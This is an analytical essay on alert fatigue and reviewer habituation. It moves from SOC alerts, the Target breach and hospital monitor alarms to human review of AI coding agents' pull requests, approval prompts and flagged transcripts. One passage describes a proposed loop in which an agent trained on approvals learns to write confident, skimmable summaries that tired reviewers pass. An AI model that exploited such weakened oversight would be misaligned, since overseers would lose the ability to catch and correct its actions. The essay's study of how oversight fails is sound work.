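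The headline claim that many ignored alerts "later become incidents" has even weaker support. It is based on the 60% of respondents who said this had happened to them. A respondent could say yes after one such alert in several years, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how dangerous a typical unread alert is.

According to another survey figure, 50% of SOC teams supposedly "hope another team member will step in", which would be direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility if it were reliable. Chuvakin, in *Anton’s Alert Fatigue*, includes the figure in a deliberate mixture of good and bad statistics and calls much of the data on the subject "befuddling, conflicting and useless". It's hard to give the figure much weight without knowing who answered or what they were asked.

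It seems safe to believe that many SOCs leave some alerts unread. More than a third of the people in the IDC survey admitted to ignoring alerts when the queue was full, even though the admission reflects poorly on them. In the Prophet survey, two in five had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they couldn't keep up. Disabling a rule would improve a SOC's figures by reducing the number of alerts that could be counted as unread.

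### The Target breach

In November 2013, attackers got into the network of Target, a large American retailer, with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to carry customers' card data out of the network, and a detection tool from FireEye raised an urgent alert. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, a security team in Bangalore saw the alert and notified Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which did not react. The tool raised more alerts on 2 December, when the attackers installed an updated version and data began to leave. Target's executives said they learned of the breach from the US Department of Justice on 12 December. The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

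*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, identifies several stages at which Target could have stopped the attack. At one of them, the FireEye tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this choice is common because SOCs that see a lot of false alarms don't want software to disrupt the business over one of them. At Target, it meant that the alert had no effect unless somebody in Minneapolis acted on it.

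There is little public evidence of alert fatigue at Target, although the case has become a standard example of it. The Senate staff wrote only that employees might have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The alert's name, "malware.binary", was generic enough to ignore, but the published accounts do not establish how many alerts the Minneapolis team received that week, how many were false, or whether anyone opened this one.

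There is better evidence of a failed hand-off. Bangalore's analysts noticed the alert and passed it on, so neither fatigue nor diffusion of responsibility stopped them from doing their part. They could then reasonably assume that Minneapolis was dealing with it. The accounts do not identify anyone in Minneapolis who had to respond, or anyone in Bangalore who had to follow up. This is consistent with unclear ownership, but it is also possible that an analyst in Minneapolis was clearly responsible, read the alert and wrongly judged it harmless.

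The Senate staff worked from media reports and outside analyses, and took much of their account of the alerts from Businessweek, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. Businessweek spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, but the Star Tribune noted that most of the sources the magazine quoted were unnamed.

Fewer false alarms might have prevented the Target breach if fatigue was the cause, but might have made no difference if the problem was unclear ownership. In that case, Target would have needed a named person to accept each alert the Bangalore team sent. The Bangalore team could at least have kept the alert open until the Minneapolis team replied. Two days passed between the first alert and the first data leaving the network, so someone would have had time to call.

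## Delayed responses to hospital alarms, and what reduced them

It is hard to say whether fatigue contributed to the missed alert at Target, because nobody timed the analysts. The best direct evidence of how people respond to alarms on ordinary shifts comes from hospitals, which have timed their staff, often on video.

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood oxygen and other measurements, and raises an alarm when one crosses a set limit or the software detects an abnormal rhythm. Each nurse usually has more than one patient, and colleagues nearby can often hear the same alarm. Few alarms need anyone to act. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) found that the share of "actionable" alarms, meaning those that need special attention or treatment, ranged from under 1% to 36% across hospital settings. As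 in security operations centers, the rest include both false alarms and accurate ones that don't matter.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, an alarm would sound every 29 seconds in a full 16-bed unit.

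Trained nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of them. This patient's heartbeat gave only a weak electrical signal in most of the monitor's leads, so the software kept missing beats and reporting that the heart had slowed or paused. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

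Many of the accurate alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, and 502 of these were real. One patient had 334 of the real episodes, and an implanted device ended each of them. Only 12 of the remaining 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have been right more than 99% of the time but might have missed these 12.

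### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses caring for children in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. According to the *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, they observed 210 hours of care and 5,070 alarms, and 13% of the alarms in intensive care and 1% of those on the ward were actionable. In both places, nurses responded more slowly when more non-actionable alarms had gone off in the previous two hours. A study of an adult ward in the same review found a less consistent pattern. Nurses took an average of 58 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest, but exposure to false alarms in particular made no difference.

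A larger video study by Bonafide's group, published in 2017, followed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, about 1 in 235, were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives an average response time of seven minutes when the nurse was outside the room, and less than one minute for actionable alarms. HealthExec gives 1.2 minutes for alarms about a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for others, so the two summaries probably use different statistical measures.

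Nurses also came sooner if they had only one patient, had less than a year of experience, or had already responded to an alarm from the same child. The same was true if no family member was at the bedside. A parent in the room can call for help, so nurses may reasonably feel less urgency, but diffusion of responsibility would produce the same pattern. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which compounds to more than a doubling over six hours.

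*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports on a Dutch newborn unit where each infant had a private room and critical alarms went to the nurses' handheld devices. Over 2,369 hours, ten infants set off 5,967 critical alarms. A nurse was often already in the room, but some alarms sounded when no nurse was there. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of these alarms.

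Many of the alarms in this unit for premature babies were very brief. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm 6 seconds, less time than a nurse might need to reach the room. Nurses were more likely to come when an alarm lasted longer or the infant was unstable. They also said they looked at the handheld device at once and considered the infant's history before deciding whether to go. The study therefore counts as unanswered some alarms that a nurse had looked at and decided could wait.

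### Fatigue or a sensible judgement?

Nurses may respond slowly to alarms because they are fatigued, or because they correctly judge that most alarms can wait. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 scoping review of 32 publications, found that most authors define alarm fatigue as a process in which frequent or non-actionable alarms overload people and make them less responsive. This definition makes the two explanations hard to distinguish, because a nurse who has learned which alarms are worthless may look the same as one who is worn out.

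Nurses often cannot respond promptly to every alarm. The 2017 study recorded 11,745 alarms in 551 hours of monitoring. If a nurse had spent two minutes at the bedside for each one, the visits would have taken 392 hours. A nurse with three such patients would have had more than two hours of visits to make every hour.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If nurses are judging alarms sensibly, they should still respond quickly when an alarm is likely to be real, and should respond faster to a type of alarm once it becomes more reliable. If they are worn out, they should respond more slowly even to serious alarms, and should get worse with time on shift or with the number of alarms from any patient. Better alarms would not restore their attention straight away, but rest might.

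Nurses responded quickly to actionable alarms, which favours the first explanation, since nurses who had stopped paying attention could not have singled those alarms out. The study's first author concluded that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered. However, only 50 alarms were actionable, and some may have been of a type that anyone would respond to quickly.

Data from three Swedish emergency departments also suggest that staff prioritised serious alarms and, when alarms became more frequent, mostly let the less serious ones wait. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 extra alarms per hour, and responses to low-severity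 alarms slowed by one second for every 4.8. The difference is smaller relative to the usual delay, because 128 extra alarms per hour would lengthen the high-severity response by about 9% and the low-severity one by about 20%.

The 15% rise per hour of the shift is the best evidence for fatigue, but nurses may also respond more slowly because by the eighth hour they have learned whose alarms are usually false. If that were the only reason, responses to actionable alarms would not slow down during the shift, but 50 such alarms across 38 nurses are too few to check this. The 2015 result is ambiguous in the same way, because a patient who has set off thirty useless alarms in two hours will probably set off another useless one.

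The evidence suggests that much of the average delay comes from sensible judgement, and some from fatigue. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said of ineffective electronic alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This attitude is reasonable when the alerts are useless, but dangerous if the same system ever sends a useful one.

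A similar case appears on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. A patient's monitor repeatedly gave false alarms that his heart had stopped, so a nurse and a doctor silenced all of his heart-monitor alarms. Nobody checked on him for about four hours, and he was dead when the nurse came to take his morning measurements. The staff believed he had probably had a fatal heart rhythm. The nurse and doctor had good reason to distrust the alarm for a stopped heart, but much less reason to distrust the others they silenced.

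The effects of shared responsibility can also be mistaken for alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe the much-publicised death, reported in 2010, of a patient whose monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before his heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. But several people were presumably close enough to hear, and each may have left the alarms to a colleague and then forgotten them.

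### Reminders in electronic records

Doctors also get alerts on screen, for example when they prescribe two drugs that interact or open the record of a patient who is due a vaccine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. It compared two possible causes of alert fatigue. One was overload, from too much work or too many uninformative alerts. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

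Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues. But acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

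If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would cut the rate to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and a fifth reminder would lower the number accepted to 0.49. But the study was observational, and the clinicians who got more reminders may have had patients with more complicated problems. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, which probably removes only part of this difference.

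The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. Of the six new reminders they tracked, only the one for flu vaccines showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. An earlier study they cite did find that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The data on drug alerts were inconclusive because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

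Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be "probability matching", which means responding to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. If 8.3% of the example team's flags are real and an engineer opens a random 8.3% of them, the engineer finds only 8.3% of the real problems flagged. Matching helps only if people can tell which flags are likely to be real before opening them, as the nurses in Philadelphia apparently could.

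### Fewer alarms

Most attempts to improve alarm response focus on reducing the number of alarms. The table summarises seven of the eight interventions in the 2016 systematic review and a later programme at a children's hospital. The figures for that programme come from Philips (2026), a company that sells patient monitors.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% (randomised) | 61% fewer | Low oxygen for over a minute in 6%, compared with 2% |
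| Disposable wires for heart monitors (randomised) | 29% fewer alarms for lost signals | No adverse outcomes |
| New electrodes every day | 46% fewer | Not reported |
| Wider limits and new priority levels, cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No rise in adverse events |
| Wider limits and new priority levels, intermediate care unit | 43% fewer | Not reported |
| Delayed alarm messages to nurses' pagers | Falling trend, not tested | Not reported |
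| Several changes on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deterioration |
| Several changes at a children's hospital | From 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day | No change in emergency calls or transfers to intensive care |

The first row shows most clearly the risk that wider limits can bring. Lowering the oxygen limit removed three alarms in five, but about four more patients in every hundred had a real spell of low oxygen lasting over a minute. The other results are more reassuring, but the evidence is weaker because most studies compared a unit before and after the change, and emergencies are so rare that a single unit could easily miss a small increase in harm.

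The eighth study in the review introduced oxygen monitoring for every patient on a ward, with wide alarm limits and alarm delays to keep alarms to four per patient per day. Rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care roughly halved. These are the best patient outcomes in the review, but they may come from monitoring more patients and can't be credited to fewer alarms.

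Delaying an alarm keeps it from sounding for problems that quickly correct themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those, but it would also have postponed the alarm for every longer episode by 30 seconds. In the randomised oxygen study, the researchers estimated that a 15-second delay would cut alarms about as much as the lower limit did, but would also delay the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

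Removing duplicates seems safer, because the staff already have the information. In the San Francisco study, one patient's persistent irregular heartbeat set off 15,296 alarms, and the same patient's fast heart rate, only just above the limit, set off another 15,433. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding the irregular-rhythm alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. One or two patients like this can set off most of a ward's alarms, and according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), between 9% and 25% of patients cause most of the alarms on inpatient wards. Adjusting the settings for a few patients could therefore prevent many of the alarms that changing everyone's limits would prevent, with less risk.

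There is little evidence that people respond better when they get fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that stopped showing irrelevant drug alerts, after which its pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. Removing those alerts could have doubled the share that pharmacists accepted even if they were no more attentive than before. For example, if they had been accepting 7 in every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would then accept 7 in 50, or 14%.

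*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) tested a manual to help intensive care nurses manage alarms, and recorded how they responded. The share of alarms that nurses handled effectively, by investigating and then either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor, rose modestly from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half of the alarms still got an ineffective response.

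Recent reviews have not found much better evidence. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied between studies, that combining measures had not been shown to work better, and that there was little direct evidence on how well staff watched over patients or whether improvements lasted. Another 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025. New monitoring technology may add to the problem. Of the 48 studies in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) that looked at alerts from wearable monitors, 30 reported mainly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions.

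### A named nurse, a backup or a dedicated watcher

Sending an alarm to a particular nurse's device makes it clear who should respond. If the nurse doesn't answer in time, the system can pass the alarm to a backup. The Houston clinics sent test-result alerts to two people at once, but here the backup has nothing to do until the nurse's time runs out.

In the Dutch newborn unit, 52% of nurses wanted alarms to go to a "buddy" nurse while they were busy with another task, but they rarely told the buddy when they were about to start one. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) also wanted responsibility for handling alarms to be explicit. These are preferences, and the pager study in the table reported only the number of alarms. None of these studies compared response times before and after introducing a backup.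 A backup might even slow the first nurse down, if nurses feel less need to hurry when they know somebody else will get the alarm.

Other hospitals employ monitor watchers, who watch a bank of screens and alert the nurses. According to AHRQ PSNet, these watchers do not care for patients directly. The Cleveland Clinic put its watchers in a separate building to monitor the heart rhythms of non-critically ill patients at four hospitals. Cantillon and colleagues studied the first 13 months and found that off-site monitoring was associated with prompt responses to changes in heart rhythm and no loss of safety. They suggested that normal activity at a nursing station might distract on-site staff from continuous monitoring, according to Healio (2016).

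This study did look at patient safety as well as alarms, but it can't isolate the effect of the watchers because the clinic introduced stricter criteria for heart monitoring at the same time, which left fewer low-risk patients to watch. A watcher also has to reach the right nurse, which adds a hand-off like the one that failed at Target.

### From alarms to transcripts

A nurse can often judge an alarm in seconds by glancing at the heart trace, but an engineer in the example team needs ten minutes to read a flagged transcript properly. Engineers therefore have a stronger reason to skip flags, and less information for deciding which to skip. More than half of the Dutch nurses wanted the trace on their handheld devices. The nearest equivalent for engineers would be for each flag to show the command that triggered it and a few lines of context, so that they could dismiss a harmless deletion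 without reading the whole transcript.

Removing duplicates should also work well for flags from agents. A faulty test that makes an agent fail the same way every night could fill a queue much as one patient filled the San Francisco alarm log, and the team could group those flags into one. Delaying flags is less useful, because a deleted database won't recover by itself the way a patient's oxygen level often does. A delay might still help with mistakes that agents usually fix later in the same run, if they do no harm in the meantime.

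Engineers may not be able to learn to recognise important flags as well as nurses recognise important alarms. A nurse who goes to the bedside quickly finds out whether the patient is in trouble, and does this many times a shift. An engineer who closes a flag unread may never learn that it was real, and could keep skipping the wrong flags for months, believing that experience justified it.

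## How scrutiny falls with repetition and when problems are rare

Nurses learn to distrust alarms because most are false. People who review agents' code have nearly the opposite experience, because most of the code is fine, but that could also teach them to look less closely. This habituation is hard to distinguish from good judgement. A reviewer who approves more and comments less after six months may have stopped reading properly, or may have correctly learned that the agent's work needs less correction.

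### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this change among people who review agent-written pull requests on GitHub. For each of the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten, they compared early reviews with late ones. The data cover 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. A GitHub review ends in an approval, a request for changes or just a comment.

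| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The table compares the two extremes. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, the approval rate rose only from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among individuals, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

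Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise in approval of agents' pull requests, from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The median size of agents' changes stayed flat, so smaller changes probably don't explain the rise. Improvement in a single agent probably doesn't either, because people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 9 and 10 percentage points.

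The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time. When they fitted a separate model to each reviewer, experience raised approval for 65% of reviewers, while a later date raised it for 46%. This evidence is weak because a reviewer's experience and the date increase together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably.

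The study's main gap is that it did not measure the quality of the agents' code. The agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved and deserved more approvals. None of the controls rules this out. If all the agents' code improved and people's did not, approval would rise for every agent but not for people.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agent would keep inspecting just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because most reviewers comment when they want something changed. If the agent's code improves, a reviewer who still reads every line will also write fewer comments.

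Better code could also raise the approval rate by reducing the number of reviews before approval, since the study counted each review separately. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval. If the agent gets the code right after one comment, the rate is one in two, even though the reviewer is just as strict.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), examined the wording of 10,104 comments from the same data. It found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code or requests for specific action, all of which might have fallen if reviewers had become careless. The average length of comments also stayed about the same. Reviewers were writing fewer comments of much the same kind, which fits both explanations.

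The follow-up did find a change when it compared comments by meaning, using software that converted each one into a list of numbers. Each person's later comments differed more from their earlier ones than a random split of the same comments would predict. This could be a sign of habituation, but it would also happen if a reviewer switched from reviewing a website to reviewing a database. A classifier using these numbers correctly identified whether a group of comments came from the later half of someone's reviews 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". The approval rate tended to change before the wording did, so a team could not rely on wording as an early warning.

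### Better code or less careful reading?

If reviewers are approving code they should have stopped, more of the code they approve should cause problems later. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) partly checked this among 802 developers at one software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

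Over this period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is consistent with reviewers having good reason to trust the code.

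Reverts are an incomplete measure of harm, though. Someone must notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. Some faults take months to appear. Reverting a change can't recover a leaked password, and people are unlikely to revert one just because it makes the code harder to maintain. Rapid growth in new pull requests also makes the revert rate look lower, because reverts come after the changes they undo.

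Developers may also repair a fault with a new pull request. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

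The company's figures also suggest that reviewers ran out of time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed reviewing as before and approved the rest with little scrutiny.

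A similar backlog might explain why reviewers in the GitHub study took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their early reviews but 13.5 hours in later ones. If so, sending each reviewer fewer pull requests would help more than telling them to concentrate.

Reviewers may also be commenting less on all code, whoever wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with traces of AI use as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests without such traces. Some pull requests without traces may still contain AI-written code, but the similar declines make it harder to attribute the fall to habituation to agents.

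### Approving an agent's actions

People are probably especially likely to habituate to approval prompts, because they can answer one in a second and may see dozens in a day. But Claude Code users' 97% approval rate doesn't show that they are careless. Most prompts are about routine commands, which an attentive user would nearly always approve. According to Anthropic, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back on some requests. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas a permission prompt is mainly about whether an action is safe.

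The company's experiment with planted dangerous commands is more informative because every tester should have blocked them. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) did, and the share fell as sessions went on.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this drop compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Repetition within the session explains few of the failures. If the blocking rate had stayed at its early level of about 17%, about 179 testers would have blocked the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. The testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, or never had reason to care about the test environment.

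Anthropic published these results to promote its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse as sessions got longer.

Anthropic's usage data, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, show that more experienced users let Claude work without approvals more often but also interrupt it more. They interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve about 20% of sessions fully automatically. Many people apparently stop checking each action and step in when something looks wrong, which works only if they notice the problem. Part of the pattern may also arise because people who give up on the tool early differ from those who stay.

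Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the loss of attention on how developers design agents. An agent typically asks for approval when it needs permission to continue, whether or not the person has followed the work closely enough to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work and trains an agent on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent will then produce more of these, and reviewers will look even less closely. The loop is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened to any deployed agent.

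One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a person using a search engine evaluates the results it returns, while a person using an agent has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Experienced users do interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support, but they may not be interrupting at the right moments.

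Proposed remedies include breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Another is to watch for reviewers who take less time but approve just as often. Its proponents acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff.

### Confident reviewers who miss defects

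Reviewers may not notice when their checking is inadequate. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers each had two tasks in which the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

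In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, the programmers produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

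These programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, so repetition did not make them worse overall. Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, and some said this made them more careful. They were about equally likely to do extra checks in both rounds, but they recognised the defect more often in the second. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

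Dissanayake and colleagues also examined how often programmers fixed silent defects after the agent had failed visibly. They fixed 12 of 24 defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, but that a single success may undo this.

The 11 tasks came from only six people, so a few more detections would have changed the result. The 9% success rate is also oddly low, because programmers fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen far below it. The defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for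 this. The result is worth testing in a larger study, but managers should not yet assume that one success makes reviewers careless.

### A million mammograms

In breast cancer screening, unlike in the studies of code review, researchers can find out later whether the reviewer was right. In the United Kingdom, two specialists independently read each woman's mammograms in batches. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, both may miss the same cancers. If one reads the batch in reverse, each specialist is fresh for the cases the other reads when tired.

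*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with more than a million women. Changing the order in which the second reader saw the cases did not improve cancer detection. The work sessions were short, however, so readers might still tire in longer ones.

In a later analysis of the trial data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 specialists as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening to estimate how many the specialists had missed. As the specialists read more without a break, the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to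 3.2%. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly.

These specialists became faster and more willing to say that nothing was wrong, much as reviewers in the GitHub study became more willing to approve. But researchers in the cancer study could check the outcomes, and they found no clear loss of accuracy, so a fall in visible effort isn't enough to show that review has become worse. Accuracy may still have declined, since the confidence interval allows for the odds of detecting a cancer to fall by about a fifth over 200 women. A Norwegian study that the paper cites found 5% fewer cancers detected per woman over the first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms.

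Mitchell and colleagues propose that teams impose breaks, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists choose the length of their sessions. They cite a study of airport baggage screeners in which those who worked for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many test threats as those who worked for 20. This advice may not suit engineers, because a transcript takes ten minutes to review, compared with 36 seconds for a typical mammogram, and the specialists read mammograms for a living. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* limits the trial's findings to screening programmes with two separate readers. The trial also examined fatigue within a session, whereas a reviewer's habits may change over months.

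### When problems are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started looking. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this "prevalence effect" in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people in their experiment missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

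Very rare kinds of target may be even easier to miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A team's agents may cause a problem every week, but any particular kind of problem might appear only once a year.

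Researchers have proposed that searchers miss rare targets because they give up sooner, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses in the laboratory happen because people get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention.

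Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer finds evidence that is L times as likely in a transcript with a problem as in a harmless one. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should escalate when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here p is the share of transcripts with a problem, F is how bad it is to escalate a harmless one, and M is how bad it is to miss a real one. The example team has 11 harmless flags for every real one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, its engineers should escalate only when the evidence is at least 11 times as likely to come from a problem transcript as from a harmless one. If a miss is 11 times as bad as a needless escalation, they should escalate whenever the evidence points even slightly towards a problem. If problems became ten times rarer, a miss would have to be about 111 times as bad to justify the same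 standard.

A deleted customer database could easily be much worse than a conversation wasted on a false alarm. But if engineers base their standard for escalating on how often they find a problem, they may become too reluctant to escalate as problems become rarer. They may also stop reading before they reach the evidence, which no change to the standard would fix.

Nobody has shown that the prevalence effect is this large when people read transcripts. In most of the experiments, people search a picture for a few seconds, whereas reviewers of transcripts read ten minutes of commands and messages. But problems are about as rare in the example team's transcripts as targets were in the low-prevalence images. Even among its flagged transcripts, only 8.3% have a problem, and many experiments treat 10% as low prevalence.

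### Planting known problems

Airports can make targets less rare with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the picture learns at once that it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require such a system. Authorities also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

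Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In the ordinary trials, 10% of the displays contained a T and students got no feedback. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either as a block in which half the displays contained a T or as planted Ts scattered through the task. With either addition, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

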